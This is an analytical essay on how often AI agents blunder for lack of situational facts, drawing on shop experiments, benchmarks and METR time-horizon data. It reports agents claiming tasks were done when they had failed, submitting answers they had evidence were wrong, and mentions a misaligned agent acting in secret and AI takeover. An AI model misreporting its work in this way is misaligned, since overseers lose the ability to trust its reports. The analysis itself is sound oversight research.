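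Anthropic's high opinion of the price and delivery check is still some evidence that it helped. Its staff saw what the agent did before and after, and the check acts on exactly the step that had gone wrong, so this is more believable than, say, a claim that reminders raised profits. But the staff changed many things at once, so their view of what caused the improvement remains a judgement.

Separating the model's share of the improvement from the scaffolding's would require at least four versions of the shop, with the old and new models each running on the old and new scaffolding. Even then, the two shares might not add up to the total improvement. A better model might check prices without a rule telling it to, so the upgrade and the rule would each get credit for preventing the same mistake.

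### Written procedures, with the model held fixed

The best evidence on procedures comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on 87 professional tasks with and without "skills", folders of written instructions that may include templates and small programs. Each skill had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task. Across 18 combinations of model and surrounding software, the average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. On office tasks, the closest category to running a shop, the average gain was about 13 points.

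The same results allow the four-way comparison that Project Vend lacks, for two successive Claude models in the same surrounding software.

| Model | Without procedures | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% |

Replacing the model added 3.6 points, which could be chance with three attempts per task. Adding the procedures to the older model added 11 points, and doing both added 12. On these tasks, the procedures helped much more than the model upgrade, but the upgrade was small. Across all the models tested in that software, success without procedures ranged from 16% to 51.5%, a larger difference than any procedure made. The change from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 in the office shop may well have mattered more than the change from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 did here.

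The average gain probably overstates how much procedures help with ordinary work, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which the guidance made no measurable difference. Passing a task also doesn't necessarily mean avoiding a blunder caused by missing situational knowledge, since some of the skills taught specialised methods rather than facts about a particular place.

When three agents wrote their own procedures before attempting the tasks, their success rates were 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no procedures. Procedures written by people had raised the same agents' success rates by 18 to 25 points. Some agents never found what they had written. Others spent effort needed for the task on writing procedures, or followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

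This affects how strongly the office shop supports either side of the argument about visible failures. People wrote the price and delivery check after watching an agent fail. A misaligned agent working in secret would have no such helpers, and these results suggest it would have trouble replacing them. It could still use checklists that people had written for legitimate work, and much of what it needed to do might resemble that work.

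More elaborate software around a model doesn't always help. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulation of running a company, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own coding programs, Claude Code and Codex, than in a minimal set-up. In the coding programs they took far fewer turns per simulated day, so they had fewer chances to look at the business and discover what they didn't know.

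### Memory, with the model held fixed

In the original Vending-Bench's one experiment on memory, Backlund and Petersson ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times at each size. The agents with larger windows earned less. All the agents used their note-taking tools about equally often, so the researchers did not think better notes explained the difference. They suggested that models get worse at picking out what matters as the text gets longer. Results varied greatly between runs and the model was small and is now old, so the exact ranking means little. But the experiment suggests that an agent with more of its history in view won't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

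Anthropic reported in 2025 that, on an internal test of long searches, context editing (deleting old material from the agent's context window) improved performance by 29%, and that combining it with the memory tool improved performance by 39%. Most of the benefit therefore came from deleting old material, and adding the memory tool improved performance by about a further 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). These are relative gains, and Anthropic, which sells the tools, did not publish the starting score. If it was 40%, the combined improvement would raise it to about 56%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web searching, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have exceeded the context window.

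Agents built to use a memory usually do worse without it. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, one agent succeeded at least once in three tries on 18 of 40 tasks (45%), but on only 10 (25%) without its memory of earlier sessions. Removing structured memory from the agent in *HyMem* (2026) lowered its score by 9 points on one test and 18.6 on another. Such experiments may exaggerate the value of memory, since an agent designed without it might have kept track in another way.

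Adding memory to a working agent gives less consistent results. *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 707 tasks, including household simulations, text adventures and online shopping. The agent solved 388 without any memory of earlier tasks, 312 with a memory that turned past successes into reusable workflows, and 441 with the paper's own memory system.

The system requires the agent to state what it expects before each action. A second copy of the model compares the outcome with that expectation and writes a note. Notes that lead to success rank higher in later searches, and notes that stop being useful disappear. This addresses all three conditions for a useful memory, since the software prompts the model to save notes, ranks the results and tracks which notes to trust.

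The researchers ran each version only once, and their system also included planning tools, so the 53 extra tasks can't all be credited to memory. On the 251 shopping tasks, the system with memory solved 41.4%, slightly less than the 42.2% the agent solved without it. The gains came mostly where the agent could learn something from one task that was useful for the next. Memory should therefore help in a shop that serves the same customers every week, but it may not help with a series of unrelated special orders.

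Other results suggest that what a memory contains matters more than having one. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested four models on simulated retail customer service. With a memory system that held no lessons yet, none of them improved measurably. After the system had accumulated lessons, the small gpt-oss-20b gained about 10 points, but the other three still showed no clear gain.

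The evidence that reminders help is more consistent. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second agent that keeps a bank of facts and decides when to bring one up. Adding this agent improved results in all three areas of a customer service test, mainly by reminding the working agent of information it had seen but stopped using. The size of the gain depends on the task. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), a system for remembering tasks to do later beat the best alternative by about 2 points on one test and 11 on another.

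No experiment here removed web access from an agent running a shop. The closest substitute is the documentation tests by Xu and colleagues, which suggest that the benefit depends mostly on whether the agent searches. But an agent needs a current source for a price that changes every week, however much memory or general ability it has.

### New mistakes that come with the tools

An agent with a memory can apply the wrong lesson. In *STRATA* (2026), one agent retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar to its own but was the opposite. It followed the steps exactly and received the test's heaviest penalty, on a task that an agent without memory solved. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found related problems in coding agents. Some copied a successful pattern into a task where it didn't belong, and others treated a superficial check that had worked before as proof that their new program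 was correct.

Agents also write redundant or meaningless notes, which make useful ones harder to find. Opus 4.8 accumulated a dozen overlapping notes in its simulated vending business. Andon Labs had seen something similar in August 2025, when a chief executive agent running on Sonnet 4 wrote many practically meaningless notes and tasks about a supposed crisis while customers waited for refunds that only people could issue. Web access can add clutter too, because each page the agent opens takes up space in the context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, irrelevant content weakens a model's focus.

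False information becomes more dangerous once an agent stores it. If Claudius had entered the supposed vote for "Big Dawg" in its CRM, it would later have found an official-looking record, with no sign that it came from one employee's unsupported claim. A browser creates a similar risk because it exposes the agent to more sellers, some of them dishonest. One precaution is to record the source of each fact and whether anyone has checked it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes a version of this that keeps an agent's stored lessons linked to the evidence behind them.

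Facts that were true when the agent saved them can also go out of date. Xu and colleagues tested agents on services with incomplete documentation. Agents with no experience of a service succeeded 63% of the time by relying on their own assumptions, while agents with valid experience always succeeded. After the service changed without notice, agents with that same experience succeeded only 23% of the time. More practice made this worse. With complete documentation, success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%. One model detected that the field it remembered was missing from the current list but used it anyway because it had worked before.

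A shop's suppliers constantly change their prices and minimum orders, so its agent can also be misled by outdated memories. If it remembers a price of $8 for an item that now costs $12, it could sell at a loss with more confidence than if it had remembered nothing. The second-round price check guards against this by making the agent look up the price again for each new request, even when it already has one in memory.

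Mistakes of this kind can also be hard to see. In the tests with complete documentation, agents failed because of outdated experience in 348 cases, and in 347 of them they told the user the job was done. The guests missing from a calendar event or a customer whose order never arrived would presumably find out eventually, but someone who relied on the agent's reports would have noticed almost none of these failures. This counts against the premise that people see an AI's failures in time to respond.

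## Do agents notice when they lack a fact they need?

Newer agents notice missing facts far more often than agents from early 2026 did, at least when they are told in their instructions that someone is available to ask. Without that instruction, even the best agents often guess.

Noticing a gap matters because most tools help an agent only if it realises it needs them. Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions for which it lacks a fact it needs. It notices the gap in 50 of them and finds the answer in 90% of those, so it makes 55 decisions without the fact. If its tools always found the answer, that number would fall only to 50. If it kept the old tools but noticed 90 of the gaps, the number would fall to 19.

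An agent that doesn't notice it lacks a fact will guess when it could have searched, asked someone, or waited. The first office agent did this when it priced metal cubes without using the search tool it had. A fixed procedure can make the agent check anyway, but it won't cover gaps that nobody foresaw, such as the one involving the onion contract.

### Coding tasks with facts removed

The most detailed test is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve and introduced three to five gaps into each. Half the tasks involve changing software and half writing database queries. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop must be to count as quick. Other tasks contain ambiguous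 or contradictory requests.

In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent can question a simulated colleague, another language model with a list of the missing facts. The colleague answers if the question is about one of those facts, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". According to the company's web page for the test, the agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't find out for itself.

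The researchers rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default. They kept a task only if models without the colleague solved it at most 5% of the time. Most gaps become apparent only while the agent is working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not look inside the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. In shops, too, an agent may not realise that it doesn't know a delivery date until it has to promise one.

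The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Muse Wonder 1.0 come from Scale Labs' leaderboard as of late October 2026.

| Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 29% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65% | – |
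| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 24% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 20% | 48% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 80% | – |

The last column is the closest published measure of a blunder rate, because each gap is a chance to blunder. GPT-5.4 failed to ask about 75% of the gaps, and GPT-5.5 failed to ask about 47%. The rate hardly changed between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

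Agents sometimes notice a gap and carry on anyway. With the colleague available, Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up in 20 of the failed database runs that the researchers classified. In 8 of those 20 (40%), it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. The shares for the other three models were only slightly lower, at 29% to 35%, although Trinh and colleagues treat this as a distinctive trait of Claude. The agents in the newsroom shop also recognised the forged board minutes as suspicious and then accepted them.

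OpenAI's models more often failed to notice any problem. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it used a database column that its own reference notes described as nonexistent.

### Is the gap closing?

The test suits this question because the researchers picked tasks that models already solved about 85% of the time when given all the facts, which leaves full-information scores little room to rise. GPT-5.4 solved 77% of the tasks with all the facts and 9% when it had to ask for them, a gap of 67 points based on unrounded scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 65% when it had to ask, so its gap can't exceed 35 points even if it solves every task with full information. Better coding explains little of the rise from 9% to 65%, because GPT-5.4 would have scored only roughly 12% if it had coded perfectly but been no better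 at asking.

(GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 have identical full-information scores in both halves of the test, to a tenth of a point. That could be a copying error, but a correction would probably change the gap by only a few points.)

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Astra in September, so the score more than doubled in under five months. A rough calculation assumes that an agent asks about each gap with probability *r*, that a task has 3.8 gaps on average, and that the agent solves any task whose gaps it has filled. The agent then succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *r*^3.8)³. For GPT-5.5, with *r* at 53%, the formula gives 25%, fairly close to the actual 29%. Astra's 65% would need an *r* of about 73%, which means it missed about a quarter of the gaps.

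The scores overstate how dependable the agents are because they count the best of three attempts, and a shop agent can't make a purchase three times and keep the best one. Astra's success rate on a single attempt is between 30% and 65%. It would be 30% if every task were equally hard for it, and 65% if its three attempts at a given task always had the same result.

Developers may also have prepared their models for the test. Scale AI has published 200 of the 300 tasks, along with a method for training models to do better on them. It lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but developers can still train on similar material. Meta, which makes the Muse models, has owned nearly half of Scale AI since 2025, so the top score needs an independent check more than most. Still, at least some of the rise is probably real, because it is large and appears in both OpenAI's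 and Meta's results.

### When nobody tells the agent to ask

In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated people who don't state all their requirements. Most of these omissions occur in information-finding tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of those cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across all tasks, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

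The same model that handled most of the HiL-Bench tasks rarely asked anything in *PersonaCUABench*. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the instruction to ask is a likely reason for the difference. Asking was also less useful in *PersonaCUABench*, because 78% of the simulated people's answers added details that were not part of the task and 9% contradicted it.

In *FDE-Bench* (2026), agents given loosely worded business requests asked questions in 80% to 100% of runs even when nothing required them to. Requiring questions made them ask 1.4 to 3 times as many, but the added questions were less useful. This comparison covered only five cases. The high rate of voluntary questions seems to conflict with the evidence above, but perhaps agents recognise a vague request much more easily than a precise one that lacks a single fact. That would be a problem for shops that use agents,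 because a customer who asks the price of a tungsten cube has made a clear request.

Agents can also succeed by guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), four models saw images from a user's point of view and had to pick the item on a website that the user meant. On 28 tasks designed to need a clarifying question, they picked the right item in 78 of 112 runs. The researchers checked what each agent knew when it chose and found that the user's answer had identified the item in only 3 of the 78 successes. In 69, at least two items still fit the request and the agent picked one of them.

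These guesses were often right, so guessing is sometimes reasonable. For example, a shop agent can assume without checking that a customer wants cold drinks cold. But an agent that habitually guesses looks competent until a wrong guess causes a serious problem.

*AM-Bench* (2026) separates guessing from asking by running each task with and without the missing information, using the same model and software. If an agent asks a question, *AM-Bench* replaces its result with its average over three runs with full information. If it asks nothing, it keeps its own result. This method is generous to agents that ask, because one question may not obtain every missing fact, but it shows how much an agent loses by not asking.

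A good test must also establish that the agent needed the fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures a hidden fact's value by how much it improves the decision, and includes decoys that describe the situation but don't affect what the agent should do. This measure is close to the working test for a situational blunder. The paper also cites evidence that simulated users are more cooperative than real people, which makes agents look more successful than they would be with real users. In the office shop, some of the people available to answer questions had made false claims, so an agent had to know whom to ask.

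### Reliability and average accuracy

An agent's confidence is another sign of whether it notices what it lacks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on web research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on τ-bench, in which the agent handles airline customers' bookings and refunds. They ran each task five times, then reworded the requests, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

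| Measure | What it captures | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new formats and reworded requests | Near the maximum for failures and formats; uneven for rewording |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the average success rate | Clear improvement |
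| Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails | Some improvement with airline customers, none on web research |

For noticing missing facts, discrimination (being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones) matters more than calibration (having confidence that matches the success rate). An agent that says it is 80% confident about everything, and succeeds 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence never varies, the agent can't use it to decide when to look something up.

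Progress is weakest in discrimination, which measures whether an agent is more confident on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails. Random confidence ratings would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents solved 16.7% of the tasks and the most accurate solved 80.0%. Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, was 0.36 for the least accurate agent and 0.80 for the most accurate. Their discrimination scores were 0.57 and 0.54, and the highest among all 15 agents was 0.75.

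The consistency score doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, but so do five failures, while three successes out of five score 0.04. A very weak agent can therefore score high, and an agent's score will fall when it begins to solve hard tasks some of the time, so slow progress on this measure is less worrying.

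Between the least and most accurate agents, the overall reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.85, closing about half the gap to a perfect score. The same gap for accuracy shrinks by about three quarters. On these figures, reliability improves, though more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues are therefore somewhat too pessimistic in concluding that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Recent models also broke fewer rules with the airline customers, though wrong refunds and charges remained the most common violation.

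Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slow change, but they publish their formulas and scores for others to check. The more serious limits are that the airline test has only 26 tasks and that the agents rated their confidence after finishing, when a shop agent would already have sent the money. The team also did not test the newest models. Among those it did test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on web research. Yet GPT-5.5 asked about twice as many of the gaps in HiL-Bench as GPT-5.4 did, so a model may get much better at asking without becoming more reliable in general.

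### Asking as a trained habit

Agents may guess simply because developers have rewarded them for it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a test of database work that compares only the final state of the database with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that looks it up. On some other tests, an agent that stops to check things may run out of steps and get no credit. If such incentives are the cause, different training should change the habit quickly.

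Experiments on small models suggest that training can improve how agents ask for information they lack. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified missing information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of missing information it identified. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

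The researchers take this transfer as evidence of a general skill. But every task in both halves was deliberately missing several pieces of information and included the same helpful colleague, so the model might have learned only that something is always missing from such tasks. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) addresses part of this objection, because its question-answering test includes clear questions as well as ambiguous ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on example answers never asked for clarification. After training that rewarded useful questions, it asked about most ambiguous queries and usually did not ask about clear ones.

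Prompting can work even faster. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. But most of the questions in the first group were only requests for confirmation.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding products that developers use on HiL-Bench tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of the tasks with its standard settings. It solved 53% after the researchers added written guidance on when and how to ask questions, a new tool for asking them, and warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Similar changes raised Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, from 3% to only 15%. Claude Code had been treating existing code as a reason not to ask, and the change that helped it most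 was a rule against inferring answers from that code. Both products still did much worse than agents that had all the facts from the start.

Indiscriminate questioning is unlikely to explain Codex's improvement. It went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and HiL-Bench tasks have 3.8 gaps on average, so many of its questions must have been about real gaps. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise most of these gaps already, but its usual instructions gave it little reason to act on them. A shop owner could get some of this benefit by adding a few lines to the agent's prompt. For the visible-failure claim, this means an agent's careless guesses in ordinary work may understate how well it could spot missing facts when it had a strong reason to look.

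## What do lengthening task horizons say about missing knowledge?

The tests of whether agents ask for missing information cover only a few months of models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated how long a task AI models can complete for models going back to 2019, and that length now doubles every three or four months. If missing facts cause a steady share of agents' failures, blunders from missing situational knowledge should be declining about as fast. But METR's tasks come with most of what an agent needs to know, so the trend may mainly measure skill at well-described work. The evidence fits this narrower interpretation better, although agents have also improved on METR's less tidy tasks.

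### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a certain kind of file from four file names. One of the longest, which takes a person eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

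The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. They estimated the lengths of the other 21 tasks. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

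p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as *t* grows. The 50% horizon is *h*, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance is 80%, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). In the 2025 results, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

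A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, or that it can do every two-hour job.

### The current figures

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
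| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks and reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth a year. Most later estimates are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, as training by trial and error took up a large share of computing budgets.

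These estimates became much less certain as the models improved. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In its January task set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the other 26 would take.

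METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the technology publication The Information reported from the update that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These numbers are second-hand, but they suggest that the slowdown had not arrived by late 2026.

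### What the tasks leave out

METR timed people who knew the field but not the particular project. This makes the comparison with an agent fair, since both start from the same description, but it also means that neither knows what a long-serving employee would. It would be like giving a newly hired shop manager and an agent the same sheet of suppliers, prices and stock, and seeing which did the job better.

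METR acknowledges several other differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, so each needs a definite right answer or target. Agents don't have to deal with other agents, few tasks involve a scarce resource or a penalty for a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* treats these differences as grounds for dismissing the chart almost entirely. The simulated vending business, with its dishonest suppliers and irreversible payments, differs from METR's tasks on most of these points.

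Kwa and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They gave their longer tasks a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature typical of difficult real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones.

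This is the best evidence in METR's data that progress extends beyond tidy problems, but it covers only a small part of the messiness range. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Running a shop with dishonest suppliers and customers who invent board meetings would presumably score high too. The scale also combines many kinds of difficulty, so an agent could improve on messy tasks without getting better at finding missing facts.

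The same researchers also read 63 failed attempts, 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks. None of the categories covered missing facts, but the researchers noticed that agents still struggled when they had to look for relevant information without being prompted to.

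### What insiders know

METR came closer to measuring situational knowledge when it tested agents on a few real tasks from its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a problem. The agents did about as well as you would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than you would expect from the maintainers' times.

If the same ratio holds for longer work, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. At one doubling every four months, agents would need about 9 to 17 months to reach 16 hours of a maintainer's time. These estimates are rough because METR had few of these jobs and the models were from early 2025.

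The contractors' extra time is also a reason for optimism about agents. They presumably spent much of it learning how the code worked, and an agent with a long enough horizon could do that too. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees often take about that long to learn their surroundings. They thought an AI with a one-month horizon might acquire context as an employee does. This is much more plausible when the answers are in files the agent can open than when it has to think of asking someone, as Mona had to before buying eggs.

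METR has also measured how much AI helps people who already know a project well. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

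METR listed the models' ignorance of unwritten project knowledge among the likely causes of the delay, along with the size of the projects, the developers' overconfidence in AI, and the general unreliability of the tools. The trial was not designed to separate these causes. It shows that the early tools were a poor fit for people with a lot of local knowledge, but not how much of the delay came from missing facts.

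METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes new data on developers' speed from a follow-up that began in August 2025. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR thought the results understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

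If the estimates for the returning developers are about right, the time they needed with AI, relative to working without it, fell by roughly 30% in under a year. This fits with agents having become better at handling unfamiliar projects, but the change is far smaller than the growth in task horizons, which lengthened several times over in the same period. In these trials, however, the developers chose what to delegate and checked the results, so some of the agents' blunders would have slowed them down without ruining the job.

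### If the risk of failure were constant

A single horizon leaves open how often an agent fails on shorter tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

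where *h* is again the 50% horizon. The chance of success halves with every additional *h*, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with every half-life. This is the earlier calculation for a plan of many decisions, with minutes in place of decisions.

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant risk of failure would be about 4.2% per hour of human work. The 80% horizon *t* would then satisfy 2^(−t/16) = 0.8, so *t* = 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5.2 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's reported 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, so it fails on medium-length tasks more often than a constant risk predicts. The real discrepancy may be larger, because its 50% horizon could be well above 16 hours.

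The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, but this is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's own curve, drawn through the 16 hours and the 3 hours 6 minutes, gives about 4 minutes. The difference would matter to a shop that lost its float on one task in every hundred. Kwa and colleagues said they had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. This supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart with a 50% bar shows little about reliability.

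### Does the risk change during a task?

Ord later changed his mind and concluded that agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on. He and another analyst, Hamilton, had fitted curves that allow the risk to rise or fall during a task. A shape value of 1 means the risk is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Hamilton's values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

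A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, so this conclusion doesn't follow from the curves. Suppose half of the tasks are easy for an agent, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a horizon of one hour. The risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. The agent then completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks and 50% of three-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to 20% in the second and 14% in the third, but only because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures.

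In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that we often can't use METR's curve to distinguish these explanations. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If the risk of failure is constant over time, and long and short tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones, four attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.4. In another analysis Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated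 attempts had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Zhao's own test used pairs of attempts. For the five leading models on METR's older set of tasks, the results are evidence against the risk staying level or falling on average, given several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. On the newer set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao leaves open whether the risk actually rises during a task or human time is just a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

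An agent with a 16-hour horizon seems to complete many 16-hour tasks nearly every time and fail many others nearly every time. Missing knowledge could explain some of the repeated failures, because an agent that starts again without the fact it needs will probably fail again. Luna, for example, kept buying candles, and Mona kept misjudging the bread. A missing skill would produce the same pattern, though, so repeated failure doesn't prove that a fact was missing. The constant-risk model, which multiplies a small risk by the number of steps, may misjudge which plans fail, because a plan's outcome may depend on a few gaps that the agent will hit every time.

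### Do longer horizons mean fewer blunders of every kind?

Longer task horizons are stronger evidence than they first appear that agents make fewer blunders from missing knowledge. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, doubling the horizon halves the number of failures per hour of work. Going from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview would then mean about 240 times fewer failures per hour. Suppose one kind of mistake had caused 5% of GPT-4's failures and had never become rarer. The horizon could then have grown at most twentyfold, even if every other kind of failure had disappeared. Any kind of failure that was common in METR's tasks in 2023 must therefore have become much rarer since.

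The argument covers only mistakes that METR's tasks give agents a chance to make. The tasks do require agents to find things out, for example by reading files or working out an undocumented rule from examples, so agents must have become better at finding available facts. But if the tasks gave almost no opportunity for a certain blunder, such as paying a fraudulent supplier, the horizon could keep doubling for years while agents made that blunder as often as ever.

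METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. titotal had argued that taking over the world would be more like driving than like Go. If that is right, software horizons are a poor guide to how fast an AI would get better at taking over the world.

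Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also found an area where agents lag. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Missing situational knowledge could explain some of the trouble with the evaluations, since METR's staff know which questions they have already answered and how they plan to use the results. But the staff might have rejected the designs no matter how much the models knew about METR. The philosophical task is a clearer sign of weak judgement, because the models were given the arguments they had to score.

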